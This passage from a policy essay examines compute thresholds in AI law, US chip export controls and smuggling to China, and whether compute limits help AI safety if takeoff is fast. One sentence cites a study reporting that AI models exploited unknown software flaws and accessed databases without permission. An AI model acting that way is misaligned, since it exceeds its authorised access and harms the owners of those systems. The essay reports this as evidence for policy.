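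Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on general data. Later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also repeat later training so often that they would constantly have to remeasure the total if it counted. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a count that leaves them out could miss large gains in capability.

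Post-training no longer always uses little compute. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose that pre-training takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning another 5 × 10²⁵. California counts both stages, so the model is over its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler's count leaves out reinforcement learning and would put the model under the threshold. California's count is the better choice, though it is harder to calculate. Generating an attempt takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer discards many attempts, so the simple formula for pre-training no longer gives the total.

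**Run-time compute.** A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts. Neither adds to its training compute. A model the size of Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 8 × 10¹⁷, or about one part in 47 million of its training compute. Even if someone used thousands of times more on one important task, the total would still be a tiny fraction of the training compute.

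*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the whole approach, because a model below the threshold might become as powerful as those above it. Older models may be unable to make good use of much more computation. According to the paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't use 100,000 times as much, though the paper also shows results that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. A threshold that counted run-time compute would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer can't know in advance. Large-scale use still needs a large data centre, so a rule like the one for data centres in Biden's order would catch some of what a training threshold misses.

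**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model learns much of what the large one can do, at a fraction of the cost. EU law tries to deal with this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that may not be enough. Take a model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens, all written by a model with 400 billion parameters:

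- Training the small model takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Generating its data takes 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The total is about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the European threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count everything they spent on the steps leading to the final system. The small model's total would then include the training of the large one, putting it well over the threshold. But this works only if the same developer made both models. A rival that bought the answers from the large model's owner would have spent nothing on training that model, and so would have little to count. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, addressed distillation more directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than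 $5 million.

### The reply that a threshold is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk. They argue that crossing a threshold should make a developer notify the government and test the model, and that the results should determine which safety measures it needs. A regulator might require some precautions at once, but should lift them if the tests find little danger. They think both Biden's order and the EU AI Act mostly worked this way, and that Hooker misdescribed them as using compute to decide how dangerous a model is.

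Several measures track risk better than raw training compute. One is effective compute, which adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in methods, so that a run counts for more if the developer uses its compute more efficiently. But effective compute is hard to measure, and the information required is usually secret. Tests of dangerous abilities are more accurate still, but they come too late to serve as the first step.

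*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the harm from a badly set threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If crossing it means only that a developer must register its model, setting it too low will cause some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on certain uses would need a more careful test. The paper suggests that thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

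Treating thresholds as a first filter answers the complaint that they cover harmless models. It does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines the models it filters out. Heim and Koessler expected other laws, such as rules for specialised models, to deal with some of these. That was reasonable in 2024, when the worry was mostly about narrow biological tools. It is less reassuring if a distilled general-purpose model can do most of what the model it was distilled from can do.

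Evidence of danger has also become more concrete. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed databases without permission. If officials can test for such abilities, they have less need for compute as a rough substitute, though they still need a way to decide which models to test first.

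### How many models cross the line?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and developers buy more of them. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many there will be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
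| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The number added each year also rises. The leading companies no longer publish the training compute for most of their models, so a count for 2026 would have to rely on outside estimates. The supply of chips gives some idea of how ordinary a run of this size has become. If the world now has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, as the earlier figures suggest, together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two hours.

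One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. According to the same forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would add only about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's work steady. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one, and a developer might not know whether the rule would cover its model until its rivals had finished training theirs.

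It isn't clear whether a fixed threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better methods make smaller runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring in companies with fewer resources, and experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to take better methods into account but allows it only to raise the threshold. The Act also requires a review only once every two years. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs would grow sixteenfold between reviews.

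Political pressure has mostly been to keep thresholds high. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the same draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold was ten times higher. A threshold determines who has duties under a law, so a law with a low threshold can still impose weak duties.

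### Workable regulation or easy drafting?

Thresholds made laws easier to draft. Three state laws and several federal bills took their figure of 10²⁶ operations from a temporary clause in Biden's order, though nobody had shown that danger begins there. A U.S. Senate bill also used the order's data-centre threshold, 10²⁰ operations a second, to define the sites it covered.

Compute thresholds did less to make regulation possible. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same main threshold, but the governor vetoed the first and signed the second. SB 53 required less of developers and exempted those with less revenue, which probably explains its success better than anything about compute. It still needs its compute threshold, because hardly any companies with more than $500 million in revenue train models above it. Even so, a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for regulating developers as companies instead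 of regulating each model, partly because a system's abilities now depend so much on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

Compute thresholds can also catch a well-funded developer that hasn't sold anything yet, which a revenue test would miss. They give a regulator an initial list of models early enough to ask questions. But the regulator still needs people who can test those models and the authority to act on the results. Thresholds also rely on ordinary legal penalties instead of control over the chip supply. They are a weaker lever than export controls and need frequent attention from lawmakers to keep working.

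Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to count, so the office could cap the compute used in training runs, whereas earlier laws only required companies to report them. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

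## Have the chip controls worked?

Export controls are harder to make work than compute thresholds, which apply to domestic developers, who mostly obey the law. The controls have to keep chips away from a rich country that badly wants them. Since October 2022 the United States has rewritten its chip controls repeatedly, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version.

### How the controls changed

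Nvidia first responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with connections just slow enough to stay legal. Chinese companies could buy them freely for a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for connection speed, so that processing speed alone could make a chip subject to a licence. It also began to require licences for exports to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips were for a data centre in another country.

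Nvidia then designed the H20. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but moved data to and from memory very quickly. That made it weak for training models but good for running them. The table shows how many of these chips China got legally. The first three rows are from ChinaTalk, and the last is an estimate from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) by Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling.

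| Nvidia chip | When China could buy it | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| H200 | From December 2025, with a licence | about 40,000 | about 40,000 |

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. This mattered for Chinese chip designers, who depended on foreign memory even when a Chinese factory made the processor.

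The Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule in its last days. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, on terms that varied by country. It would also have required licences for the weights of some of the most advanced models. Companies had until May to comply with most of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

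The withdrawal left people unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) stated in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that such sales had needed a licence all along.

Policy on sales to China itself changed direction twice in 2025. In April the administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. It allowed them again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December the administration allowed sales of the H200, a better chip than any it had previously let China buy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the seller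 had the chips tested in the United States and checked its customers. Exports of a chip to China also could not exceed half of that chip's sales in the United States. Few H200s had arrived by November, which suggests that a licence from Washington was no longer enough to restore sales to China.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over a network is not an export. A Singaporean company could therefore put restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent all of them to Alibaba.

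BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. The rule covers these data centres "wherever located", although the summary of CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) places them in the embargoed countries.

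Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points, on the same performance score that the 2022 rule used. We can convert it into chips:

1. An H100 scores about 16,000, so 12 million points is about 750 H100s.
2. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s do 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second.
3. In a year they would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

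A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold at one data centre therefore can't train a leading model there. But the rule adds up chips across sites only if they work together as a unit, so the developer might rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be enough to run models for many customers.

The rule applies to old chips too. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those that take on a large Chinese customer later will also need a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

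A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the chips might be sent on to China. American companies are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, replacing a plan that covered nearly the whole world with one aimed at Chinese customers and a few transit countries.

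The rule leaves two gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users, and BIS would have to trust or inspect a data centre to know that a Chinese customer was using its chips only for that. It also covers only data centres abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

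Suppliers reacted at once. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. In early December it was still too soon to tell how much computing power Chinese developers had lost.

### How many restricted chips reached China?

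Smuggling was a small business in 2023 and a very large one by 2025. The published estimates are:

| Source | Period | Smuggled chips, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or perhaps 1.1 million and up | None given |

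CNAS (2025) counted about 140,000 chips, and the table uses the conversion of that count in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The SemiAnalysis figure is 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power, which would run about 1.1 million H100s if a data centre needs 1.4 kilowatts for each, as in the earlier example. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the number of H100-equivalents could be well above that. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips.

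SemiAnalysis's figure is at least one and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate, but the two don't clearly conflict. SemiAnalysis published almost a year after Epoch AI's period ended, and smuggling may have continued at the same pace or faster. The top of Epoch AI's range is also 1.6 million. The agreement among CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

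Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz (2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at at least $11 billion in 2026. Some of these servers contain only ordinary processors, but prices of around $400,000 each suggest that many were built for AI.

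Individual cases also show how large the trade has become. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least about that much, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips. But sellers kept filling orders far larger than their customers' visible businesses could use, which suggests that a lack of basic checks was part of the problem. The chips would also have been easier to track if they had regularly reported their location.

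Smuggling is only part of what Chinese companies obtained. ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI compute they could use, whatever its source:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | |

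By this count, about half of China's AI compute came from renting or smuggling chips that its companies could not legally import. Grunewald similarly put the share at almost half in November 2026. The number of rented chips is the least certain part of the count, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rented to Chinese customers.

The controls therefore let many chips through. Even so, companies in China have a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, only about 14% of the world's AI compute. By the figures given earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had more, with 3.3 million at the end of 2025.

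### How much can China make for itself?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, as Nvidia's output grows faster. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate, which Feith of the Hudson Institute quotes as 62,000 to 160,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300, against 6.9 million for the United States. The US figure counts chips that American companies design, though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

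Chinese chips also lag in quality. By Feith's figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the ratio could reach seventeen by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, described Chinese chips as prone to defects and spread across many developers. Both problems make it harder to assemble the huge clusters that train leading models.

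These figures suggest that the controls on equipment and memory have worked much better than those on finished chips. A smuggler can resell a server within days without the maker's help. A lithography machine is much harder to hide and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running, as Flynn and Allen had argued. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, the Institute for Progress's range for Huawei is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers brought in 480,000 in 2025 alone, so they may have been a bigger source of compute for China than Huawei, its most advanced chipmaker.

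Even Huawei's output is partly foreign. Intermediaries got processors for it from TSMC by hiding who the buyer was, and its chips have used stockpiled foreign memory. The number of chips Huawei sells therefore overstates what China could make if the controls worked perfectly.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. Investors took it as a sign that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

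DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and had published the details of V3's training. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula from the last section, that took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1, which V3 matched or beat on many tests.

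V3 shows that a skilled team can make up for a great deal of missing compute. It is poor evidence about whether a real chip shortage would stop such a team, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first version of the controls had allowed. The $5.6 million figure also excludes the experiments before the final run, which also needed chips. American developers could apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers to far larger clusters.

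DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on its next models, while Alibaba needed most of its own just to serve customers. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or sympathy, but these statements are more believable because they also revealed a weakness to customers and investors.

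Measurements of Chinese and American models consistently show a gap, though not a large one. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

A gap of months looks small next to the difference in compute. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train on American models' answers, so the gap between models probably understates the gap in the ability to make new discoveries. Some Chinese developers also have better chips than the controls were meant to allow. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents show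 that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Did the controls buy time?

To show that the controls bought time, their supporters need to estimate how much smaller the gap between the United States and China would have been if China had been free to buy chips. The gap alone is not enough evidence, because American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have spent far more on data centres since.

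China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue when the controls began. If its companies had gone on buying a fifth of the world's AI compute, they would have had about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, which is 1.4 times ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. The compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so by this rough calculation the difference equals about three months of growth.

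The answer depends heavily on the chips that China rents. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader replied that this delay shouldn't matter, and that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other but not with the people who started it. If rented chips are excluded, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the controls would have set it back about seven months.

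Both figures could be too high or too low. China's share of purchases might have fallen anyway as American spending took off, in which case the controls achieved less. They may also have achieved more, because the calculation leaves out what Chinese factories would have produced with unrestricted equipment and counts a smuggled chip without technical support as equal to one in a well-run American data centre. A delay of between a few months and a year seems plausible. That is much less than the "years" that aogara expected in 2022, but the United States achieved it while allowing over a million H20s to be sold and leaving overseas data centres open to Chinese customers for four years. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the controls did as the government applied them than of what strict controls could do.

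### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The opposing argument is that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Before them, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have now made about half of the AI compute in China. Besides Huawei, at least nine others, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, have sold AI chips in the thousands. These companies have gained customers who would once have bought from Nvidia, and money to spend on their next designs. Flynn had predicted this from the example of the TaihuLight.

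But a larger share of a restricted market doesn't prove that the industry grew faster. Blocking most imports raises local producers' share even if their output doesn't change. Critics would need to show that China now makes more or better AI chips than it would have without the controls, including those on equipment. That is hard to argue while Huawei's best chips are slower than an American chip from 2022 and a memory shortage limits how many it can finish.

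They would also need to show that, without the controls, China would have been content to depend on Nvidia. The Chinese government was already subsidizing chipmakers heavily before 2022, and it built up its battery and solar industries without any foreign ban. The clearest evidence against this is its restrictions on the H20, which suggest that it wanted its own chip industry enough to give up foreign chips that its developers needed. The controls may have strengthened that resolve by giving China reason to fear losing its supply again, but the resolve remained after they were removed.

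The objection becomes stronger over longer periods. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 assumes that China still can't get foreign memory, and it would be too low if Chinese companies such as CXMT learned to make enough high-bandwidth memory. If China eventually builds a complete supply chain of its own, foreign governments will have no chokepoint left. How much that matters depends on when the decisive period for AI comes. Someone who expects it before 2030 can reasonably accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for a lead now. But if it comes in the 2040s, using the controls now may mean losing that leverage before it is most needed.

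Some supporters of controls worry instead about their design. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say they strongly believe in some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. The history of the H20 chip supports their warning. The United States banned it for three months, during which, according to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China. Lifting the ban did not bring back the lost sales.

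### Does slowing China make AI safer?

American officials judge the controls by whether the United States stays ahead. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, predicted that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS justified the rule by warning that China would use AI for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. People who worry about losing control of AI need a different argument for the controls, because a misaligned system could be a disaster whichever country built it.

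The best argument that the chip controls help safety is that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, American ones could spend several months testing a dangerous model without being overtaken. But the controls don't make anyone use the time this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, so a company that paused would lose ground to its American rivals first. A lead over China is useful for safety mainly if the American government requires all the American companies to slow down together, and so far it hasn't.

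Delaying Chinese developers has another benefit that doesn't depend on American restraint. Many of them publish the weights of their models, so an ability that appears in a closed American model may become available to anyone once a Chinese developer catches up. If that ability is finding flaws in software, companies have a few more months to repair their systems. This benefit is modest, but it exists even if the controls slow China down only a little.

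However, the controls may intensify the race. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that competing countries would be tempted to trade safety for speed. A developer short of compute may also have less to spare for safety testing. Geoffrey Miller predicted in 2022 that China would see the first rule as the start of an arms race. China's later behaviour fits the prediction, though several years before the rule its government had already announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030.

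The rivalry has also spread to other goods. In October 2025 China announced worldwide controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-technology products need. At the end of that month the United States and China agreed to a truce (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The United States put a one-year hold on a rule that extended its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies, and China suspended the new mineral controls.

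The truce shows that the two countries can bargain over export controls even while they compete. aogara had worried that the United States would lose its leverage by cutting off chips too early, but a government can also bargain by offering to ease restrictions. In this case the United States got minerals in return, not safety standards. China's refusal of the H20 suggests that such offers are losing value, because China no longer wants every chip the United States is willing to sell. An American government that hopes to trade chips for a safety agreement may have only a few years in which China would still accept.

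Smuggling is a more practical obstacle to any agreement that limits training runs. Such an agreement would need a reliable count of each country's chips, and the controls have given Chinese companies strong reasons to hide theirs. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Gathered in one place, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days.

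## Does control over compute still help if takeoff is fast?

The Biden administration took more than twenty months to prepare the October 2022 chip controls, and for four years after that, Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. A takeoff lasting days or months would be over before a government could draft a comparable rule. Control over compute can therefore help in a fast takeoff only if governments have it in place before the takeoff begins.

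### Moving the work earlier

What a government would need to do before a fast takeoff depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If ordinary training produces AI systems that behave well, governments have little to prevent. If alignment takes deliberate work that developers can learn to do, governments need to make sure developers do that work on every early advanced system, which means setting standards and monitoring how close developers are to building one. If alignment needs something like a mathematical proof, almost every early attempt to build an advanced system will be dangerous, and governments need to stop people from trying. In a fast takeoff, all of that prevention has to happen in advance, and limits on compute are one of the few ways to do it.

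On this view, there is still useful work to do if takeoff is faster or alignment is harder, but it has to be done earlier. Some measures look worthwhile at any speed. Governments can monitor who has compute and what they use it for, so they can respond. Developers can protect their computers much better against intruders and make careful testing routine before their systems become dangerous.

Even on this argument, most AI governance work matters mainly if takeoff is slow or alignment is fairly easy, and some of it could do harm otherwise. Fast takeoff and difficult alignment probably also go together, since people who expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities often expect it to break the safety methods that worked before. If they are right, governments would have the least time when alignment is hardest, and would have to limit compute before seeing the best evidence of danger.

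### Why the two explanations share a cause

Control over compute works only if advanced AI needs a great deal of it, and that need is also a reason to expect gradual progress. People who trust compute controls because AI needs huge data centres have therefore already given up much of the older picture of takeoff. Their evidence for the controls is also evidence against some of the fastest takeoffs, which weakens the claim that the controls work at any speed.

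If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could be enough, control over data centres would achieve little whether takeoff lasted a week or ten years. If much more hardware is needed, control could work, but governments would have to use it earlier if takeoff were fast.

But a large project can have a fast takeoff too, and people now discuss this version most. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run many of them at once, and their discoveries can make the next systems better and cheaper to run. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A takeoff there might be very fast, but the government would know where the data centre was. It would still need inspectors on site and the legal power to stop the work.

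### How long before a rival catches up?

A limit on compute also has to survive algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, worked out in 2026 what this implies for a pause. Suppose that the leading developer stops while a rival with a fraction *f* of its compute carries on. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, the rival draws level after

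*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

Carlsmith used a halving time of eight months, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023. A rival with 10% of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, and one with 1% needs about 6.6, or 53 months.

Several other estimates are close to that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. But some recent estimates are much higher. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on a common scale, is sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, counts all stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year,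 with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates between 16 and 60, and settled on 20 as an overall guess. Carlsmith's formula then gives much shorter times:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Rival with 10% catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's assumption | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
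| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| MIRI, highest main result | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure how fast developers can match existing results with less compute. For each level of performance, MIRI finds the model that has reached it with the least training compute and tracks how fast that record falls. Unlike the first developer to reach a result, a developer copying it knows that it is possible and can train on the older model's answers. A rival chasing a paused leader has these advantages too, so this catch-up rate is the relevant one for a pause.

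The compute needed to match a given model can fall quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. Under Carlsmith's assumption, a tenfold saving would have taken 27 months.

The data behind the high estimates are poor, though. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that the result depended on models such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing those models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. The two sides' forecasts of the saving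 over the following year were fairly close, at 20-fold and about 13-fold.

The calculation also assumes that methods would keep improving at the old rate during a pause. Carlsmith expects them to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them with less compute for experiments. A commenter under *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* made the same point about the past, arguing that researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind most of their discoveries if computing had not become cheaper. Another participant thought that hardware limits would still fail eventually. Both can be right, since a shortage of compute could delay better methods without preventing them.

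### Do better methods help small projects?

A rival with little compute may also benefit less from each discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature contributed less than a further tenfold gain, so the total for small models was less than a hundredfold.

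Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that save more compute as training runs grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less for a run of 3 × 10¹⁶.

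If this holds for the largest models, a government that keeps a rival's training runs small also keeps the rival from getting the full benefit of new methods. The catch-up times in the table would then be too short, especially for a rival with 1% of the leader's compute. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to runs 100,000 times larger. Their evidence also concerns changes to model design and training, while Ho thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which could help small projects more.

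### Would a shortage of chips stop AI from speeding up its own research?

Automated research could shorten all of these times, and it is also the most likely cause of a fast takeoff. Economists have since extended Yudkowsky's 2008 equation for self-improvement to include the difficulty of finding new ideas, which tends to rise as researchers use up the easy ones. In their models, the outcome depends on the return to research, which is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Without any new chips, AI research accelerates if the return is above one and slows down if it is below one.

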